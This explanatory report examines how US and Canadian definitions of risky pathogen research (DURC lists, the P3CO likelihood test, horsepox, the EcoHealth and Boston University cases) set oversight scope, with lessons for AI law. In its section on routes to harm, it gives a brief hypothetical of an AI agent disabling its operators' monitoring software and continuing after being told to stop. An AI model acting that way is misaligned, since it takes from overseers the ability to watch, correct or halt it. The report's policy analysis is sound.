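# How Official Definitions of Catastrophic Risk Shape AI Safety Work

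## What an official definition of risk contains and what it sets in motion

An official risk definition is the wording in a law, policy or agency mandate that determines which dangers the document covers. Governments have written such definitions for toxic chemicals, pathogens and, in the past few years, artificial intelligence. The document's rules apply only to what falls within the definition, which usually takes up a few lines at the front or back and looks like a formality. Whoever drafts those lines therefore also decides which projects someone has to review and which dangers no one is assigned to address.

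American policy on dangerous pathogens has the longest useful record of how official definitions work in practice. After the anthrax mailings of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who could hold certain pathogens, and the government has since changed what counts as risky biology several times, most recently in July 2026. AI laws are much younger, so there is less evidence of what their wording has done.

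### From wording to work

An official definition of risk sets the scope of work that somebody must review, report, test or stop. Meeting this duty takes staff time and sometimes affects whether a grant goes ahead.

US policy on "dual use" research, legitimate work whose results could also serve harmful purposes, shows the steps. Much of biology fits that description, so in 2012 and 2014 the government wrote policies for a smaller category, dual use research of concern (DURC). The policies listed 15 agents and seven experimental effects. *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication of Dual Use* (2014), a guide for laboratories from the National Institutes of Health, describes the procedure. A scientist who works with a listed agent notifies a review committee at her institution. The committee confirms that the agent is on the list, asks whether the experiments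 could produce a listed effect, and if so judges whether the work meets the definition of DURC. The institution reports the outcome to the funding agency within 30 days. If the work is DURC, the institution has 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risk, and the agency has another 60 to finalize it.

A project outside the scope goes through none of this. For a project inside it, the institution must set up the committee, appoint a contact person and train its staff before anyone has found a problem. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, published a worked example in which a Dr. Jameson plans experiments with a virulent strain of *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia. Jameson doubts that anything in his laboratory is DURC, but he has to submit the proposal anyway because all work with a listed agent needs review. The policy therefore used the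 list to determine who needed a review and the DURC definition to determine who needed a plan.

### The five elements of a definition

Regulators of physical hazards routinely split a risk into parts. For example, British officials who write permits for biogas tanks use *SR2023 No 1 generic risk assessment*, which lists a source, a pathway and a receptor for each risk, along with a judgment of how serious it is. The officials then try to break the link between source and receptor. Definitions of catastrophic risk can be split in a similar way, into five elements.

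NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of answers for institutions, reproduces the one-sentence definition of dual use research of concern (DURC). In plain terms, DURC is life-science research that experts can reasonably expect to yield results someone could turn directly into a serious and widespread threat to health, farming, the environment, military equipment or national security.

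| Element | What it settles | Wording in the DURC definition |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | What the danger comes from | "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" from life-science research |
| Route to harm | How the source leads to damage | "directly misapplied" |
| Required likelihood | How probable the danger must be | "can be reasonably anticipated", on "current understanding" |
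| Size of harm | How bad the damage must be | "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" |
| Who must comply | Which people and bodies carry the duty | Nothing in the sentence; a separate clause of the policy supplies it |

The *source* here is mainly what researchers learn and make, rather than the pathogens they store. The United States already regulated possession of the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, through FBI checks on staff and physical security for laboratories. NIH pointed out that those rules did not apply to research information, and the DURC policies filled that gap. Drafters have to judge how broadly to define the source, and their choice has large consequences. In a discussion of chemical risk, the National Academies used the example of a regulator who can define the hazard as dioxins, a narrow class of compounds, or as the thousands of organochlorines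 to which dioxins belong. The broader definition puts much of the chlorine industry in question. Drafters can also either list the covered items (a list-based definition) or cover anything able to cause a described harm (a consequence-based definition). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses a consequence-based definition, which it labels "risk-based".

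The *route* depends heavily on the word "directly". NIH told committees to ask whether anyone could misuse a result as it stood, or whether misuse would first require significant further scientific advances. The government later changed the phrase. UCF's *Category 1* (2025), guidance for researchers at the University of Central Florida, gives the newer wording, which covers results that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". This clearly includes a finding that needs a small adjustment before it becomes dangerous, which was debatable under the old phrase. The newer wording also omits "broad" before "potential consequences", which lowers the bar for the size of harm.

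In the definition's wording on likelihood, "reasonably anticipated" applies to the research result, so experts must be able to foresee that the project will yield the knowledge in question. The misuse only has to be something that "could" happen, so nobody has to show that a terrorist is likely to try. NIH nonetheless asked committees to consider how much skill, money and time misuse would take, and to describe its likelihood in phrases such as "highly likely" instead of percentages. Two careful committees could easily reach different answers on the same proposal.

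The definition of dual use research of concern was at first less specific about the size of the harm. An early one-sentence criterion, in the *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006) from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, referred only to "a threat". The words "significant" and "broad" were added later. Adjectives like these leave reviewers to judge how much harm qualifies. A legislature can instead set a numerical threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

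Readers of a definition most often overlook *who must comply*, partly because this tends to appear elsewhere in the document. The 2014 policy applied to any institution that took federal money for life-science research and worked with a listed agent, and it required review of even the institution's privately funded work with those agents. A company with no federal money still had to follow the select agent rules on registration and background checks, but it could run the same experiment without a DURC review. Newer rules have the same gap. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, described a recent US policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and called on Congress to extend screening to buyers who are not federal grantees.

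### Two ways to get the boundary wrong

An official definition of risk can leave out dangerous work or cover harmless work. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) uses the legal terms for these errors. Given the regulation's purpose, a definition is under-inclusive if it omits cases it should cover, and over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation.

Covid is the standard example of a risk that a narrow definition can miss. It kills a small share of the people it infects, but it devastated the world because it spreads so easily. A definition that required high fatality would have excluded a virus like it. In 2022 the biosecurity board proposed extending review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times. A definition can also be too broad. In May 2025, President Trump ordered tighter rules on gain-of-function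 research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced trait. Several experts told Science that the order's wording was vague and too broad, and could curtail studies with little risk and high potential benefit, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Suppose a country has 1,000 pathogen projects, ten of them dangerous, and nobody can tell in advance which ten. A narrow definition covers 50 projects, including six of the dangerous ones, so officials miss four and burden 44 harmless projects. Widening the definition to cover 300 projects, including nine of the dangerous ones, means they miss only one but burden 291 harmless projects. The White House faced a similar choice in 2024, when it increased the number of studies that need special review but stopped short of a wider proposal from the year before,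 according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

Officials face a trade-off between covering harmless systems and missing dangerous ones when they only raise or lower a threshold on a fixed measure. If the measure tracks the danger badly, a definition can make both errors at once, and a better measure would reduce both. Schuett found this problem in general definitions of AI. Some describe AI as systems that achieve goals, which includes harmless game-playing programs and excludes a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians. He proposed defining the scope of regulation by the specific risks that policymakers want to reduce, and by the technical approaches, uses and capabilities that cause them.

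How wide a definition's scope should be also depends on the duty it imposes. Including a safe project does little damage if the result is an hour of a committee's time, but a great deal if the project ends. A wide scope therefore makes more sense with a light duty than with a ban. NIH appears to be trying something like this with its own biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards while removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research.

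Vague wording creates a different problem, because nobody can tell in advance whether it will make a policy too loose or too strict. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long advocated stricter controls, told *Science* that the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

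Of the five elements, the route to harm matters most for AI, and three routes come up again and again.

*Misuse* is harm caused by someone who deliberately uses a technology to do damage, such as whoever mailed anthrax spores in 2001. In an *accident*, nobody intends harm. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) recounts how a series of serious safety lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 helped persuade the government to pause funding for some gain-of-function experiments. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be an AI agent that, while doing a routine task, switches off the software its operators use to monitor it and carries on after they order it to stop.

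An ordinary accident happens when equipment or a person performs badly, such as when a freezer door fails or a technician mislabels a vial. In a loss of control, the imagined agent may be performing its task very well, but people can no longer control it. These routes to harm overlap in practice. A loss of control can begin with a careless setup or with a malicious person who deliberately releases an agent without a working off switch. A definition that covers only misuse would include the malicious release but exclude the careless setup, even if both caused the same damage.

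The DURC definition covers only misuse, since an accidental leak does not count as misapplying research. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, includes harm "through accidental release" in the biology definition in its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk*. American officials dealt with accidents under separate safety rules, and the U.S. Government still defines "biosafety" (preventing unintentional exposure and release) separately from "biosecurity" (preventing theft, misuse and intentional release). A route to harm that one definition omits is a gap in oversight only if no other instrument covers it. The same check applies to any AI law that leaves out loss of control.

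### What happens to work outside the definition

Leaving work out of a definition does not forbid it. Under the DURC policies, even work inside the definition was legal, and NIH expected most of it to go ahead with precautions. NIH said institutions could review research beyond the listed agents and experiments, but "it is not required", and added that such research might also be DURC. For instance, computer modeling of a listed pathogen needed no review, although by 2022 the biosecurity board was discussing software that might identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

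When an official definition omits a danger, people whose work creates that danger escape a burden, while those who guard against it may lose the justification for their funding. Suppose a government tells a testing agency to check whether AI models can help build biological weapons, but gives it no instruction about loss of control. Companies and universities may still study loss of control, but the agency has no mandate to hire people for it, and a manager with a fixed budget will tend to pay first for what the mandate requires. Philanthropists or companies may or may not fund the missing work.

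### What would count as evidence

It is unclear how much of what laboratories, agencies and AI companies do follows from the wording of an official definition, and how much from money, politics or their own choices. Several kinds of records provide evidence, but each has a weakness.

Counts of reviewed projects are the most direct evidence. A low count can reflect a narrow definition, but also institutions that fail to report or a field with little such work, so the count needs to be compared with the number of projects that could have qualified. Stopped grants are good evidence when the funder cites the definition in its decision, and weaker when the government wanted to cut that field anyway. Publication records change slowly and many things affect them, but if papers on a listed pathogen decline while papers on a similar unlisted one do not, the list is a plausible cause. For AI, the closest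 equivalent is test coverage, meaning which dangers evaluators test models for. The dates of those tests are crucial, since a law cannot have caused a test that a company was already running.

The text of a policy is a poor substitute for records of how it was used. Under the 2012 policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), officials could ask scientists to voluntarily remove sensitive details from their papers. By 2017 no department or agency had reported using that option in the plan for any DURC project, according to a White House statement that the National Academies quoted.

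## Lists of pathogens and experiments: which research was reviewed

The first major American proposal for reviewing risky biology, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), did not depend on a list of pathogens. It came from a committee of the Academies' National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee observed that existing rules controlled who could hold dangerous pathogens and protected laboratory workers from infection. But no national or international body had the authority to weigh a planned experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits.

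The National Academies committee proposed to fill this gap by reviewing seven classes of "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon. The classes applied to microbes in general, and one included making a harmless microbe harmful. A list of known pathogens can't cover that kind of experiment because it doesn't start with a pathogen. Some 400 biosafety committees, most of them at universities, were already registered with NIH to review genetic engineering. Under the proposal, they would review experiments first and refer hard cases to NIH. The National Academies committee wanted this review at every institution, public or private, regardless of who funded the research.

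The policy that the government adopted eight years later covered much less. It still listed seven kinds of experiment, but it applied to them only if they involved one of 15 named agents and the work was connected to federal money.

### How the pathogens got onto the list

In 2004 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, much as the Fink committee had suggested. The board proposed an oversight framework in June 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). The framework introduced the category "dual use research of concern", explained how to recognize it, and recommended that scientists and their institutions check their own projects for it. Like the Fink committee, the board concentrated on what an experiment might do to a pathogen. *Policy Case Study* (2018), by Berger, DiEuliis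 and colleagues, points out that the restriction to 15 named pathogens and toxins came later, with the federal policies.

For more than four years the government did not put the framework into practice. Then, in late 2011, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted one to *Science*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The two groups had each modified the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. An NIH institute had funded both projects.

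NIH had funded this research to learn what would make H5N1 more transmissible, but the Congressional Research Service found that NIH did not know the results were dual-use until the scientists submitted their papers. Nobody had been required to ask at the proposal stage whether the work might make a dangerous virus spread more easily, though the answer would have been clear from the stated aim of the grants.

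The biosecurity board therefore had to review experiments that were already finished. In November 2011, it first recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The government endorsed this advice but could not force the journals to follow it. Kawaoka and Fouchier then revised their papers, and the board heard a classified security briefing. On March 30, 2012, it unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for publication of a revised version of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

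The White House had released its first DURC policy one day before that vote. Anthony Fauci's institute had funded the experiments, and his written testimony to the Senate, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012), described the policy as "concurrent" with the attention to the two studies. The Congressional Research Service went further and called the new policies a response to the controversy. The ferret experiments probably explain the policy's timing better than its wording, since the board had recommended most of the approach in 2007, although the list of agents was new.

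### The review, step by step

Amy Patterson, an NIH official who worked on the policy, explained it to university administrators in June 2012. Her slides for the talk, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012), describe the review as a series of filters, each applied only to research that passed the one before. A proposal to study how H5N1 might adapt to mammals shows how the filters work.

The reviewer first checks whether the agent is on the list of 15, which requires no judgment. The list includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola and smallpox viruses, two livestock viruses and botulinum toxin. Highly pathogenic bird flu is also on the list, so the proposal moves to the next step.

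Next come the seven effects. The reviewer asks whether the work is likely to:

- make the agent more harmful
- weaken immunity or vaccination against it
- help it resist treatment or escape detection
- make it more stable or easier to spread
- change which hosts or tissues it infects
- make a host population more susceptible to it
- recreate a listed agent that has died out

One effect is enough for research to be reviewed, and the H5N1 proposal could easily produce two. The effects resemble the Fink committee's classes, but each now refers to a listed agent, and the class that covered making harmless microbes dangerous is no longer included.

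In the third step, which is the hardest, reviewers judge whether the work meets the DURC definition. The biosecurity board's experts spent months on two H5N1 papers, and a third of those voting still dissented on one of them.

If the answer is yes, the funding agency works with the scientist or institution on a plan to reduce the risk. They can change the design of the experiment, add safety or security measures, check whether existing drugs and vaccines work against the agent, watch for further worrying results, or decide how and where to publish. If none of this is enough, the agency can ask the researchers to leave out details voluntarily, classify the research, or refuse or withdraw funding.

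The 2012 policy gave these duties to the federal agencies that funded or conducted research. They had 90 days to review their projects and report to the White House, then had to report twice a year after that. The 2014 policy applied the same scope to federally funded institutions. It took effect in September 2015, and institutions that ignored it could lose federal funding.

All 15 agents on the list were already select agents, so laboratories knew whether they held any of them, and this made the list easy to adopt. But research on a harmless virus can produce dangerous knowledge, and a list drawn from rules about materials will tend to miss such research.

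### How many projects the filters caught

NIH's first review found 785 projects that used a listed agent, 381 at outside institutions and 404 in its own laboratories. It judged ten to be DURC. Seven involved influenza, and the others involved the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague and botulism. In each case, NIH and the researchers agreed on measures to reduce the risk.

About one project in 80 that passed the first filter turned out to be DURC. All ten were at outside institutions, which is a little odd. NIH's own scientists may have done less dangerous work with the same agents, or NIH may have judged its own laboratories more leniently. The published totals don't show which. At the same Senate hearing, the Department of Homeland Security put 5 to 10 of its 225 research projects in its highest tier of concern, according to CIDRAP's *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate*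 (2012). That is 2 to 4 percent, although the department may have counted differently from NIH.

A more recent figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) cites NIH officials as saying that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. These projects passed the first filter, which is not the same as NIH finding them to be DURC. Many grants run for several years, so adding up the annual figures would count some projects more than once.

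The difference between this range and the 785 projects of 2012 does not show that the policy drove scientists away from the listed agents. NIH gave the later figure as a rough annual estimate, and it isn't clear that it covers the same kinds of projects as the 2012 inventory. Even if the number of projects did fall, attributing the decline to the policy would require a comparison with similar pathogens that were not on the list.

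The government has much better data. Twice a year, the health department's funding agencies must tell the White House how many projects used a listed agent, how many of those were likely to produce a listed effect, and how many met the DURC definition. With these three numbers, an outsider could see how many projects each filter removed. GAO found that the department shared such information with other federal officials but not with the public, and recommended publishing it where appropriate. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

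In 2012, NIH had to look at 785 projects to find ten that needed a plan, even with a list of only 15 agents. Without the list, it would have had to start with every life-science project it funded.

### Horsepox, a case outside the list

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by University of Alberta scientists who had synthesized horsepox virus, which is related to the smallpox virus and is thought to be extinct. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, funded the project, hoping to develop a new smallpox vaccine. Two leading journals had already rejected the paper, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018).

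Horsepox does not cause disease in humans, but critics worried that synthesizing it could help someone recreate smallpox. Gregory Koblentz, who directs a graduate program in biodefense, argued that the market for smallpox vaccines was very small and the potential for misuse very large (George Mason University, *Mason Biodefense Head Sees Little Reason to Recreate Horsepox in Lab*, 2018). In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans, who synthesized the virus, called their project dual use research of concern, but argued that it required training and facilities that few people have and could lead to better vaccines and cancer treatments.

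The American DURC policies nonetheless did not cover it, for more than one reason.

The list included smallpox virus but not horsepox virus, so the project would not have met the first condition for review. The seventh effect, recreating an extinct agent, applied only to extinct agents on the list, so it would not have covered this experiment either, even though it seems to describe it.

A private company funded the work, and the American policies applied through federal funding. However, private funding alone would not have exempted a federally funded American university if the work had used a listed agent.

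The scientists worked in Canada, but American policy could still apply to a foreign laboratory that received an American grant. The 2012 policy would have covered Fouchier's H5N1 project, at his laboratory in the Netherlands, because NIH paid for it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, published a week after the paper, considered what would have happened if an American university had done the same work with an NIH grant. It concluded that the DURC policies would probably still not have applied, because horsepox was not on the list. If horsepox had been listed, American policy still would not have covered the work, because it was privately funded and done in Canada. A longer list would have closed the gap only for American grantees.

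Berger and colleagues concluded that US biosecurity policies, followed exactly as written, would not have applied to the project, but that biosafety rules probably would have led to a review. A university biosafety committee would have asked whether the virus could infect staff or escape. It would have asked about misuse only if the university had chosen to go further than the federal DURC policy.

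There is also a reasonable argument for leaving horsepox off the list. The virus is a very close relative of vaccinia, the virus in the traditional smallpox vaccine, and Berger and colleagues thought it might be no riskier. This argument is persuasive about the virus itself but less persuasive about the methods, which were what worried most critics and were the kind of information the DURC policies were meant to address.

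### Canada's wider rules

Canadian law covers a much larger set of pathogens. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, applies to all human pathogens and toxins in Risk Groups 2 to 4, the upper three of four classes of danger. It covers both natural and synthesized pathogens. A facility needs a license to work with them, and a research institution must submit a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing biosafety and biosecurity risks, including those of research with dual-use potential. The Public Health Agency of Canada checks whether institutions follow their plans. The law applies to facilities whether or not they receive government money.

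The University of Alberta had submitted such a plan. Noyce and Evans wrote that they also obtained the necessary institutional approvals, commissioned a legal review, and had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate their paper. The agencies did this at the scientists' request, so the Canadian account doesn't really contradict NTI's complaint that there had been no clear or routine process for weighing the risks before publication.

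The experiment went ahead under Canada's wider rules, and the paper was published. The broad scope of those rules meant that the university needed a system for considering dual-use risk, which an American university working only with unlisted agents did not, but it did not guarantee that anyone would refuse the experiment. If the scientists should never have done it, the Canadian rules were too weak in the duties they imposed, since their scope was already wide.

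### The case for a short list

In 2013 the government asked the public whether its list was too narrow. The replies appear in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), published with the final policy. Of 18 comments on widening the scope, 11 supported keeping or narrowing it, and seven supported expanding it. Eight warned that expansion would harm research. The result isn't surprising, because most of the organizations that replied were research institutions, which would have had to do the extra reviews.

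One commenter proposed dropping the list of pathogens and reviewing any research that might produce one of the seven effects. This would have brought back something close to the Fink committee's plan. The science office kept the list of 15 agents, saying that many institutions had never done such reviews and needed a well-defined set of projects to start with. It promised to consider a wider scope once the policy was running.

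Reviewing only listed pathogens and experiments reduces the work for scientists and the government. The Congressional Research Service judged that examining all federally supported life-science research for dual-use problems would place "enormous burdens" on both. With a list, a scientist who works on an unlisted plant virus can quickly tell that she has nothing to submit. An institution can also train its staff to apply a list consistently, which is much harder with a phrase like "significant threat".

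Definitions that extend beyond named pathogens can also cover too much. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to produce or possess smallpox virus, and defined the virus to include any derivative with more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. According to Berger and colleagues, scientists who worked on other poxviruses feared prosecution for ordinary research, because most of those viruses are at least that similar to smallpox.

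The burden of a wider scope may have been smaller than the commenters feared, though. One institution told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that it already checked all its genetic engineering and all its work in high-containment laboratories for dual-use concerns, so a wider federal scope would not add to its workload. This is only one institution, and probably an unusually well-organized one, but its experience suggests that a university with a working biosafety committee can add a question about misuse with fairly little extra work.

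Officials acknowledged that work outside the list might also be DURC, and institutions were free to review it. But according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, the federal government would not oversee those reviews, so institutions that did them took on extra work without a federal check on how well they did it.

The list also became outdated. It contained no coronavirus, and NIH was still using the same 15 agents to count projects in June 2024. The health department added certain laboratory-made combinations of SARS viruses to the select agent list in November 2021, but this did not add them to the DURC list. GAO classed a coronavirus experiment published in 2015 as gain-of-function research of concern, yet the DURC policies did not require review of such work. The government partly filled this gap by adding other policies rather than changing the list.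 These included a funding pause that began in 2014 and, from 2017, a separate department-level review known as P3CO.

Any review done before the work begins would miss some dangerous results. Australian scientists looking for a way to control pests produced a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. Mousepox was not one of the 15 agents, but a longer list would not have helped much, because nobody anticipated the result. The DURC policies tried to deal with such surprises by requiring institutions and agencies to watch for new findings during projects, but this duty did not cover projects outside the list.

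### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy that would have replaced both DURC policies and the P3CO review with a single system. Its first filter covered all select agents and toxins, along with other human pathogens from the two highest risk groups, rather than just the 15 agents. The filter was still a list, and it would probably still have left out horsepox virus.

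Federal agencies had until May 2025 to align their own rules with the policy, and some universities wrote guidance for their scientists based on the new categories. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the policy. There is therefore no record of reviews under the wider list to compare with the ten DURC projects of 2012. The policy that followed in July 2026 defined its scope by consequences instead.

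## The likelihood test: why only four projects reached top-level review

The government had tried a definition based on consequences before the 2026 policy. In December 2017 the US health department (HHS) adopted a review process called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). It covered proposals that a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and that someone had made more dangerous. Because the process had no list of pathogens, it could in principle cover a coronavirus experiment, which the list of 15 agents could not. By the end of 2024 the department had reviewed four projects.

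### The two conditions and the exemptions

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that meets two conditions. It must be likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people. It must also be likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death. An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen, or enhanced pathogen for short, results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence.

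Many dangerous viruses meet only one of the conditions. MERS, a coronavirus found in camels, kills about 35 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it spreads poorly between people. Covid is harder to classify because the framework sets no minimum fatality rate, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it is "highly virulent". The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that 1.1 percent of US cases were fatal, far below the rate for H5N1 bird flu, but GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of P3CO, gives the Covid virus as an example of a pandemic pathogen.

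The framework also does not count a pathogen as enhanced if it circulates in nature or was recovered from nature, however dangerous it is. The same exemption applies to pathogens that scientists modify during surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing, or while developing and producing vaccines. For example, vaccine makers often need strains that grow quickly, and the exemption lets them make these without a department-level review.

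### Who decided what the department saw

A proposal first had to pass the ordinary scientific review for grant applications. The agency that wanted to fund it then decided whether the work was reasonably anticipated to involve an enhanced pathogen. The agency referred the proposal to a review group in the department only if it decided that the work met this test.

In practice the agency was nearly always the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most such research. A NIAID program officer looked for proposals that might qualify, and a NIAID committee decided which to refer.

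The department's group then applied eight criteria. Among other things, the potential benefits had to justify the risks, no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and the laboratory had to show that it could handle an accident. If a proposal failed any of the eight, the group had to recommend against funding. But GAO found that the funding agency did not have to follow these recommendations, because the National Security Council had determined that only that agency could award the money or attach conditions. NIAID, as the funding agency, therefore decided which proposals the department reviewed and, after the review, whether to fund them and on what conditions.

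The White House had recommended in January 2017 that all federal agencies set up reviews like this. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS was the only agency that did, and the only one that reported funding research on enhanced pathogens.

### What happened to the four projects

HHS's *Research Reviews*, the department's public account of the process, gives these outcomes:

| Referred | Project | Outcome |
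|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu viruses become airborne | Funded with conditions |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Funded with conditions |
| 2019 | Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | Enhanced-pathogen work dropped, the rest funded |
| 2024 | Details not public | Nothing funded |

The two projects from 2018 had already passed scientific review in 2013 and received money before the 2014 funding pause stopped their riskier experiments. NIAID referred them when P3CO replaced the pause, and it released the funds in 2019 after the department's group asked for changes. So NIAID referred only two new proposals in about seven years, and it did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work in either.

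Official accounts of the 2019 project differ. HHS now says that its group found the enhanced-pathogen work "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed". In 2023 GAO wrote that the group had found the proposal acceptable with extra safety measures, and that NIH funded it after the scientists switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. Both could describe the same decision, since a proposal that needs changes is not acceptable as it stands. But HHS's account suggests that the department rejected the work, while GAO's suggests that the department would have allowed it with precautions and that the scientists or NIH chose to drop the enhanced pathogens.

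### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

GAO mainly criticized the framework for having no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told the auditors that some people could take the phrase to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, while others could take it to mean that one was certain. The framework referred readers to a 2016 report by the biosecurity board for examples, but GAO found that the examples mostly repeated the definition.

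The choice of standard can change the number of referrals a lot. Suppose NIAID receives 20 proposals that might produce an enhanced pathogen. One is almost certain to, three have a 60 percent chance each, six have a 20 percent chance each, and ten have a 2 percent chance each. An officer who requires near-certainty refers one proposal, one who requires better-than-even odds refers four, and one who thinks 10 percent is enough refers ten. On average, the six proposals with a 20 percent chance would together produce 1.2 enhanced pathogens, slightly more than the near-certain proposal, but the two stricter officers would not refer them.

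Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. Staff at the department and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) acknowledged that the wording was open to interpretation and that more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined. GAO pointed out that NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion when deciding whether to refer a proposal. The guidance is some evidence that NIAID did not read the phrase as strictly as it could have, although it doesn't show how staff applied it.

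GAO recommended that the department work with its funding agencies to set a standard, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO reported in January 2026 that the department still had not done so as of December 2025, nearly three years after the recommendation. The department had also not acted on a recommendation to tell the public more about who sat on the review group and how the group applied its criteria. The group's chair had defended the secrecy about its members as a way to protect them, and officials said staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research.

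### The bat coronavirus grant

The most contested decision not to refer a project concerns EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that received an NIH grant in 2014 to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would start infecting people. Some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to a cell, from eight coronaviruses and inserted them into a bat virus called WIV1. The hybrids could infect human cells.

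P3CO did not exist when this work began. EcoHealth's partners had built two hybrid viruses by September 2015, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, which obtained NIH records. But NIAID decided against sending the grant for P3CO review, as an NIH spokesperson confirmed in *US Grant to Wuhan Lab on Bat-Based Coronaviruses Didn’t Get Review*, a report in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal.

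NIH officials gave GAO two reasons. The bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens. And NIH did not anticipate that the experiments would make them more virulent or transmissible in humans.

The first reason is weak because the framework defines an enhanced pathogen by what the experiment produces, and scientists can start with any pathogen. Bird flu did not spread easily between people either, but NIAID still referred bird flu projects, presumably because the experiments might have changed that. However, the framework isn't perfectly clear on this point, and GAO described P3CO as covering work on pathogens that already had the potential to cause widespread disease.

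The second reason matters more, and it depends entirely on the likelihood test. After EcoHealth reported that it had built hybrid viruses, NIH required it to stop work on any that grew more than a set amount faster than the parent virus. Officials told GAO that they used growth as a warning sign because they had little data on how virulent or transmissible these new viruses were. So NIH thought enhancement was possible and planned for it, but did not "reasonably anticipate" it. The less scientists know about a virus, the harder it is to anticipate what an experiment will do to it, so a test like this can exempt some of the experiments with the most uncertain results.

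Critics argue that the project should have come under both the 2014 pause and P3CO. Defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the hybrids were no more transmissible. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of this research, told the reporters that the leaders of NIH and NIAID had "systematically thwarted" P3CO. One disputed grant can't establish that, but it does show that the institute could settle a close question without the department's reviewers seeing the proposal.

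### The Boston University experiment

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original Covid virus and infected mice with the hybrid. It killed 80 percent of the mice, while the original strain had killed all the infected mice in earlier research. Emily Erbelding, a NIAID official, said the university should have discussed the experiment with her institute first. CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions* reports that she told Stat the team's initial grant application had not precisely specified the work.

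The university argued that P3CO did not apply because it covered only proposals that HHS was considering for funding, and the scientists had paid for the experiment with university funds. NIH then asked why their paper cited five NIH grants. Boston University says in *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* that two of the grants had paid for shared equipment and that the scientists had cited the other three by mistake. In Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*, the team's director conceded that the rules were not completely clear, calling it "a murky world".

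If the university is right about the money, nobody had to apply the likelihood test. The timing of the experiment could also have exempted it. Under P3CO, officials reviewed proposals before they were funded, and Zimmer and Mueller reported that officials generally did not apply this review to experiments that scientists thought of after receiving a grant.

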